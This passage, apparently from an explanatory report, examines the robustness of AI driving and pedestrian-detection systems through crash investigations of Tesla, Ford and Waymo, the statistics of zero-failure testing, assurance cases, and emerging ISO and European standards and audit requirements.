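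In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into FSD running red lights and driving the wrong way, citing 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA does not define this problem by poor visibility. Some incidents may turn out to involve unusual road layouts, but many could be ordinary errors, like the 9.8 misses in clear weather. These incidents are a reason not to judge such a system only by how it handles fog.

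### Two Ford crashes at night

Poor visibility played a smaller part in two fatal crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in a hands-free mode called BlueCruise hit a stationary car at night after traveling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). Three people died in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026).

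This looks at first like a loss of robustness, apparently caused by changes in speed and lighting. The model's emergency braking had done well in the standard tests, in which it approached a stopped car at no more than about 50 mph. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera system detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, about 13 metres away, with too little confidence to trigger braking.

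Ford, however, told the investigators that current systems of this kind would probably lack the confidence to brake for a stationary car at night and at such speeds. BlueCruise's cruise control also ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph by design, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and braking suddenly for them is dangerous too. That trade-off is defensible for the cruise control alone, but it is much harder to defend when drivers are allowed to take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. The hazard came from allowing the system to operate well outside the range in which anyone had shown that it worked.

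The driver was supposed to make up for this, and Ford used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. The camera software warned drivers who looked away for five seconds, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If a half-second glance was enough, a driver could spend 90% of the time looking elsewhere without a warning. The driver in San Antonio was distracted, probably by the navigation display. The driver in Philadelphia was over the alcohol limit and holding what looked like a phone in front of the windscreen, so the camera software recorded her as looking ahead. She was also driving about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone, which BlueCruise allowed. The NTSB found that at the legal speed, the car would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the force of the crash.

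Better performance at night might have prevented both crashes. A lower maximum speed or a stricter check on the drivers might also have prevented them, and Ford could have introduced either without improving the sensors.

### Waymo's recalls for floods and road works

Waymo's taxis have no driver to hand over to, so they need other fallbacks. In May 2026 the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because, according to NHTSA (2026), their software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. An empty taxi had entered a flooded road in Texas on 20 April. According to the recall documents, quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car may slow but not stop "in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane".

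A flood is a changed condition, but the quoted defect is in how the car responds to it. A car that has already detected the water needs a rule that makes it stop, rather than a better detector.

The cause of another recall is less clear. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It would be a loss of robustness if the cars failed to recognise cones in an unfamiliar layout, but bad decision-making, as with the flood, if they recognised the cones and drove through anyway.

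The report describes no crash. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, which is a good example of a fallback for a whole fleet. The restriction reduced the cars' exposure to the hazard, the first factor in the chain, and Waymo didn't need to know which explanation was right to impose it. The restriction after the April incidents was to last until Waymo had better procedures for freeway closures, and the May incidents followed within weeks. The company then restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June. Only a company that controls its cars can use this kind of fallback. Tesla could restrict FSD through a software update, but its customers would still be on the road, driving themselves.

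### Limits of the crash records

These cases are good evidence of how a fragile component can contribute to harm, but not of how often it does, partly because people report crashes far more than near misses. In the fog example, 180 of the 200 foggy encounters end in a safe handover, and none of those would appear in a crash database. Someone who read only the crash reports could easily conclude that the fallback never works.

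The reports are incomplete even for crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In August 2025 NHTSA also opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports, which Tesla blamed on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025). Ford's data programmes don't transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag opening, and NTSB concluded from large differences between manufacturers' reporting that the national data are probably not comprehensive. A company with better records may therefore appear to have more dangerous cars.

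Nine crashes in poor visibility also mean little unless we know how far the cars drove in it. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles with the system on. If 1% of those miles are in glare, fog or dust, nine crashes amount to one per 1.1 million miles. If the share is 5%, they amount to one per 5.6 million. Comparing that rate with the system's rate in clear air would show whether it lacks robustness, and comparing it with the rate for people driving similar cars in the same conditions would show whether it is more dangerous than a human driver. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model. That will help, but the totals won't separate out the miles driven in poor visibility.

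Most of these crashes also had several causes, and responsibility cannot be divided among them in shares that add up to a whole. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Volvo's emergency braking might also have done so, as might software that kept a record of the woman's earlier positions. If any one of these changes would have been enough, it makes no sense to attribute a third of the death to poor robustness. One can instead ask which change would prevent the most harm across all the journeys a car makes, including those in clear weather. A single crash can suggest changes to consider, but it does not provide enough evidence to rank them.

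The NTSB attributed none of the three fatal crashes it investigated in Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia to an attack, so we can't use them to estimate how often attacks injure people. We also can't get that estimate by putting a laboratory attack's success rate into the chain and keeping the other probabilities from fog that occurs by chance, because an attacker can wait for a dark road, a fast car and a driver looking at a phone.

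## What tests, standards and audits can show

A carmaker has to decide whether to buy a pedestrian detector before any crash records exist, so it needs assurance that the detector has the properties its maker claims. Checklists, tests, mathematical proofs and assurance cases can all contribute, but they support different claims.

### Assessing a combined requirement

An assessment can cover robustness and safety under one heading without hiding a weakness, as long as it doesn't average the results. In the ALTAI example, the detector averaged four despite scoring one for attack, because it scored five for everything else. It would fail if the company required at least three in every group.

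*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the expert group's heading "technical robustness and safety" but splits it into four parts: resilience and reliability, robustness to attacks, fallback plans, and accuracy and uncertainty. Of the seven checks that cover these parts, five are tests and two are what the paper calls controls, such as confirming that spare components exist.

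Splitting the heading helps only if each part has a demanding check, and some of the checks are easy to pass. For attacks, the assessor examines whether anyone has done adversarial testing, but not what the testers found. The only check on accuracy and uncertainty is calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A detector that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time would pass. Buscemi and colleagues don't present their list as exhaustive, and an assessor could add a minimum recall and a maximum success rate for attacks.

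Separate assessments can also leave something out. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aircraft, railway and car industries, treated robustness, resilience and the estimation of failure probabilities as separate obstacles to certification, and excluded cybersecurity. That is reasonable for a white paper, but a carmaker has to make sure that somebody else covers attacks. Setting a minimum score for each assessment also doesn't reveal failures caused by how the parts interact. For example, an attacker who makes a car brake hard by confusing its detector is exploiting the fallback plan, so testers have to attack the whole car with that plan switched on.

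### Checklists, tests and proofs

As with ALTAI, a completed checklist shows only that somebody answered the questions. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into questions for companies that build systems to screen job applicants. They want the questions to help companies collect evidence and to make developers think, but leave measuring whether this works to future research. They also warn that a company building on another firm's language model may lack the technical information it needs. "We don't know" is then a useful answer, because it shows a buyer what evidence is missing.

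A test result shows what a pedestrian detector did with particular inputs. A single miss disproves the claim that it never misses anyone, but the detector can pass every test and still miss someone in conditions that weren't tested.

A formal proof covers every input in a bounded set, including inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a simple detector calculates a score of 3a − 2b from two measurements, a and b, and reports a pedestrian when the score is above zero. In one picture a is 1 and b is 0.5, so the score is 2. If each measurement can change by at most 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. It can't fall below 1.5, so no permitted change will make the detector miss this pedestrian.

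For a neural network, a program can repeat this kind of calculation through many layers. The limits it calculates often get looser at each layer, so it may fail to prove something that is true. In its draft on statistical methods, ISO (2025) describes formal methods as potentially "sound", because they can provide guarantees, but sometimes incomplete, because they can't check every property. Statistical methods are not sound, but they can test far more of the possible inputs and find counterexamples.

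The main weakness of a proof is that it covers a small set of inputs. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, gives the example of a picture that a classifier correctly labels as a car. Engineers might prove that the label stays the same when they rotate the picture by 5 degrees, but the guarantee doesn't extend to other pictures. Even 10,000 such proofs cover only a sample of 10,000 pictures, so any conclusion about the next picture still depends on statistics. Like the formula for stable predictions, such a proof also doesn't show that the label is correct.

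A proof that a network is robust may not hold when the hardware changes. A cheaper chip may store numbers less precisely, which can alter the network's answers. ISO recommends statistical checks after such a change to see whether the network still meets its thresholds.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 test encounters. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of this result is

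(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

If a system completes 3,000 tests without a miss, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would end without a miss. A single miss among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%. For n tests without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing a miss rate below one in a million would take about three million tests.

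The true miss rate may be much lower than the bound. A perfect detector would always pass all 3,000 tests, and one that misses 0.05% of people would do so about 22% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 encounters are video frames of 100 people, with 30 similar frames of each, the company has closer to 100 independent tests, and the bound is about 3%.

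The tests also have to represent the conditions of use. If 2% of encounters take place in fog, a representative set of 3,000 tests contains 60 foggy ones. If the system passes all 3,000, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% overall but about 4.9% in fog. A company that wants a bound of 0.1% in each of five conditions needs 15,000 tests. Extending that bound to each of the ten pairs of conditions, such as fog with a dirty lens, takes another 30,000.

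The result does not cover conditions missing from the test. Suppose the company tested no encounters in snow, which makes up 1% of use. In the worst case, the detector misses everyone in snow, and the overall miss rate could be about 1.1%, eleven times the bound.

Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a miss. If the company tries ten equally bad versions, each on fresh tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Reusing the same test pictures is worse, because the engineers may fit the detector to them. The company should keep a final set of tests that it uses only once, and report how many versions it tried beforehand.

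The bound also does not apply to an adaptive attacker, who searches for cases where the detector fails rather than presenting it with random ones. A detector that passed all 3,000 tests could still miss a person wearing a particular printed pattern 100% of the time.

### An assurance case for the pedestrian detector

An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim and states the assumptions behind that link. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* describes a four-step method for building part of such a case. A team lists the AI-specific problems that could make the system unsafe, breaks each one down into goals, and writes requirements that are clearly either met or not met. The team then measures the system and corrects it until it meets every requirement. The paper applies the method to the track detector of a driverless regional train, covering wrong labels, artificial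 training images and lack of robustness.

For the pedestrian detector, suppose the claim is that in fog, at up to 50 km/h, the car injures at most one pedestrian per 10,000 encounters. In the earlier chain, a miss in fog led to a dangerous action half the time, the safeguards then failed half the time, and 40% of the people in danger got hurt. Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so one miss in ten injures somebody. The detector may therefore miss at most 0.1% of people in fog. A short case, with invented figures, might look like this:

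| What the company has to show | Requirement | Robustness evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are right | A second person checks 10% of them, and the error rate is below a set limit | No |
| Artificial fog is a fair substitute for real fog | Miss rates in the two differ by at most 0.05 percentage points | Indirectly |
| The detector copes with fog, rain, low sun and a dirty lens | It misses at most 0.1% of people in each | Yes |
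| The detector resists attack | It misses at most 5% of people wearing patterns designed to defeat it | Yes |
| The list of conditions is complete enough | A separate team looks for new weaknesses and finds none that break the 0.1% limit | Yes |
| The car reacts in time | At 50 km/h it stops within 25 metres of a person coming into view | No |
| The safeguards work in fog | The radar and the driver prevent at least half of the collisions that would otherwise follow a dangerous miss | Only for the radar |
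| The estimates hold in use | Injuries and emergency stops by drivers stay below set rates | No |

The robustness evidence supports one step of the argument, that the detector rarely misses people in the conditions on the list. The claim about injuries also depends on the car's reaction time, the safeguards and monitoring during use, and the *Landscape* method doesn't supply all of this. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* acknowledges that dealing with AI-specific problems gives no estimate of the probability of harm, and warns that fixed thresholds for a component can create "a false sense of confidence" about the whole system. Nobody can be sure, either, that meeting all the goals is enough to establish the claim. For example, a case for Mars Polar Lander's software could have had evidence for every goal and still omitted the 12-metre rule.

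Working back from harm also shows where effort would help most. If better safeguards failed only 10% of the time in fog, one miss in fifty would injure somebody, and the detector could be allowed to miss up to 0.5% of people. The company could then support its claim about the detector with about 600 foggy tests without a miss instead of 3,000, but it would have to test the safeguards thoroughly.

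The row on artificial fog is probably the weakest. The *Landscape* method compares a model's performance on real and artificial images, and checks whether its artificial neurons respond similarly to both. These checks are sensible, but the difference they allow between real and artificial fog has to be much smaller than the miss rate the company wants to prove. Even if the detector missed nobody in artificial fog, showing that its miss rate in real fog was within 0.05 percentage points of that would take about 6,000 real encounters without a miss. With that much real data, the company would no longer need artificial fog for its final test. Artificial fog is more useful for training and for finding weaknesses early.

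Attacks need different treatment here than in the railway example, where the team excluded them because a risk analysis had found their likelihood negligible and because researchers disagreed about the value of testing for them. The likelihood argument may hold for a train, but anyone can wear a shirt with an adversarial pattern in front of a car. Disagreement about the value of a test is a poor reason to leave out a real danger. The method requires a team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of use to approve such an exclusion, and the company would benefit from adding a security specialist. Even the 5% limit in the table assumes that few pedestrians will wear such patterns, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

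An assurance case can still be wrong, but a carmaker can see which step it disagrees with. It might accept the figures for fog but reject the assumption about drivers. The evidence in the table can't show that one injury per 10,000 foggy encounters is acceptable, so somebody has to defend that rate separately.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, gives background on existing methods. Part 2, an international standard published in August 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods. As of June 2026, ISO still listed Part 3, on statistical methods, as under development, although voting on the draft had closed.

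ISO's draft of Part 3 has the most practical detail. It would require developers to record their robustness objectives and measures at the start, justify their thresholds, and evaluate each part of the system's domain against its own threshold, so that good results in sunshine could not make up for bad ones in fog. Developers would also have to test each kind of disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations.

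Once the system is in use, the developers would have to collect representative data regularly and use it to check the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the system keeps learning, they would have to test each updated version on the old data as well as the new. This could reveal that a detector had learned to handle snow but become worse in rain.

The draft also allows for robustness through fallback plans. If the car hands over to the driver in fog, testers can usefully measure how reliably it detects fog, but the case above also needs evidence about what the driver does next.

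The draft sets no numerical thresholds and covers attacks in much less detail than other disturbances. To measure adversarial robustness, it recommends counting wrong answers under changes up to a fixed maximum size. Like the distance formula, this test may not cover a printed shirt. ISO advises using some other measures, such as estimates of the smallest change that would alter an answer, only to compare models. A carmaker should therefore be wary of a supplier that quotes one of these scores alone as proof of robustness.

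### European standards and the Spanish guide

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for most of this work, adopted Part 1 in December 2023. Part 1 is still a technical report, which provides information and sets no requirements. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

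These categories are easy to confuse. Tamponi and colleagues call Part 1 the "existing harmonised standard" on robustness, although they also correctly identify it as a technical report. A detector maker that relied on the first description would be wrong to expect a presumption of compliance. The report also contains little to comply with, because it describes methods without requiring any.

The draft European standard that was supposed to fill this gap, prEN 18229-2, has changed subject from accuracy and robustness to transparency. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gave the draft's title as "Transparency". DIN, the German standards body, still lists it under the old title but with a summary about transparency. Robustness is now a separate project, the planned EN 18229-5, which began on 4 August 2026 according to DIN's *AI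 trustworthiness framework*. Accuracy became Part 4 on the same day.

The new division matches the Commission's original request, which lists accuracy and robustness separately, as StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows. Another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, covers attacks, including adversarial examples, and has been open for comment since 7 May 2026. It includes criteria for judging organisational as well as technical solutions, whereas Article 15's paragraph on cybersecurity mentions only technical ones. Neither draft gives a presumption of compliance yet. A company could eventually need three standards for a single article, which takes more work than one but makes it harder to overlook a failure in any of the three areas.

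Article 15 applies to the first high-risk systems from December 2027, only 16 months after the robustness project began. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional fast track for delayed AI standards. If the public consultation on a draft has a positive result, the two bodies can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a flaw reported during the consultation could remain in the first published version.

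Until standards are available, companies can use guidance such as the robustness guide from the Spanish agency AESIA, last revised on 10 December 2025. The guide is not binding and came out of a Spanish trial in which companies, experts and potential regulators worked together. AESIA planned to update it after the EU amended the AI Act. Its reference to prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness is out of date.

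The guide recommends examining several properties, four of which also appear in the draft of Part 3. For the pedestrian detector, they would mean roughly the following:

- Stability: a slightly blurred picture gets the same answer.
- Sensitivity: a small change in the picture changes the estimated distance to the person only a little.
- Relevance: the detector responds to the person and not to the stripes of the crossing.
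- Reachability: over a series of decisions, the car never gets into a dangerous state, such as driving towards someone too fast to stop.

Reachability is the closest of these to safety because it concerns the car's actions over time. It is also the hardest to test statistically because the number of possible sequences of actions is enormous. ISO advises using statistical methods for it only when the range of outputs is small enough.

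The guide's worked example is a system that detects false reports. AESIA suggests taking equal numbers of true and false reports, changing 5% of the words in each at random, and checking whether the classification stays the same. This is an easy way to find a system that depends too heavily on particular words, but it is a poor test of resistance to somebody who wants a false report to pass, because that person will choose carefully which words to change. A random change can also reverse a report's meaning, for example by replacing "never", in which case a changed classification may be correct. AESIA calls this a test of sensitivity, although the guide's definitions would make it a test of stability.

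### General or sector-specific standards

It is unclear who should supply the numbers missing from the draft of Part 3. Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards leave companies too much freedom to choose convenient tests and thresholds. They want general standards to set shared principles and terms, and further standards for each field to list the relevant disturbances and recommend tests. They also want the standards bodies to run an online collection of recommended methods, where companies could propose new tests and share experience without waiting for the next edition of a standard.

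Researchers tested the robustness of two disease-detection systems in different ways, though both use the same broad type of neural network. They tested one, which finds kidney cancer in tissue samples, against six kinds of attack. They trained the other, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A company could run only one of these tests and call its system robust without checking for the danger the other test covers.

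The example supports testing for the particular use more strongly than it supports standards by sector. Both systems belong to medical imaging, so a single standard for that sector would have the same difficulty as a general one unless it were much more detailed. It could require both kinds of test for every system, but so could a general standard.

Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted a small number of general standards, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. A small set is easier to write and update, which matters because the work is already late. General standards also cover systems that don't fit neatly into one sector. The pedestrian detector could fall under separate standards for cars and traffic lights, which might set different limits for the same model. The Centre also wanted the general standards to be clear and prescriptive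 enough for specific uses, but Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible.

The Commission's request to the standards bodies allows both approaches, asking for standards that deal with risks common to AI systems, with specifications for particular uses where relevant. An earlier version of prEN 18229-2 combined general requirements with a method for adapting them to particular fields, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from ISS, Serbia's standards body. The scope of the new accuracy part, as StandICT.eu gives it, is "not specific to any particular sector" and mentions no such method.

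General standards seem better suited to prescribing procedure than specific thresholds. They can require any company, whether it makes cars or X-ray software, to name the conditions, set thresholds before testing and report each result separately. The right thresholds depend on what happens after a failure, and the people who know that usually work in the sector. Tamponi and colleagues are right that somebody has to write the thresholds down, because otherwise each company will choose its own. Their online collection could help, provided companies publish the tests their systems failed as well as those they passed.

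### What the 2026 auditing study measured

An audit assesses whether the available evidence is good enough to support a particular claim. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, studied what a method for auditing robustness should include. They derived 43 requirements from 74 of the 2,890 records they found in a literature search. 128 practitioners then rated all 43 requirements and made 586 substantive comments.

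Raters agreed or strongly agreed in about 81% of their ratings. The researchers classed 41 of the 43 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported. In response to comments, they added a 44th requirement, on components and services that outside suppliers control. Nobody rated it, although it could matter a great deal to a carmaker that buys its detector from another company.

The study measured agreement with the requirements, but Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how effective those requirements are in real audits. The 5,504 ratings came from only 128 people, who each gave 43, so they are not 5,504 independent opinions. High agreement is unsurprising for requirements that researchers drew from published work, since few professionals would object to defining an audit's scope or recording its limits. The survey is still useful because it makes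 people designing an audit less likely to forget something experienced people consider important.

What auditors can find also depends on their access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between auditors who can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs, those who can inspect the model's internals, and those who can see the company's code, data and records. An auditor who can only run the pedestrian detector could repeat the 3,000 tests but could not find out that nine earlier versions had failed them. An auditor with the company's records might find that out, but the records would not show how the detector responds to a printed pattern that nobody had tried.

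Researchers could test whether the 44 requirements improve audits by planting known weaknesses in several systems and giving the systems to two groups of auditors, only one of which used the requirements. They would then compare how many weaknesses each group found and how many false alarms it raised. Showing whether better audits lead to fewer injuries would take a further study.
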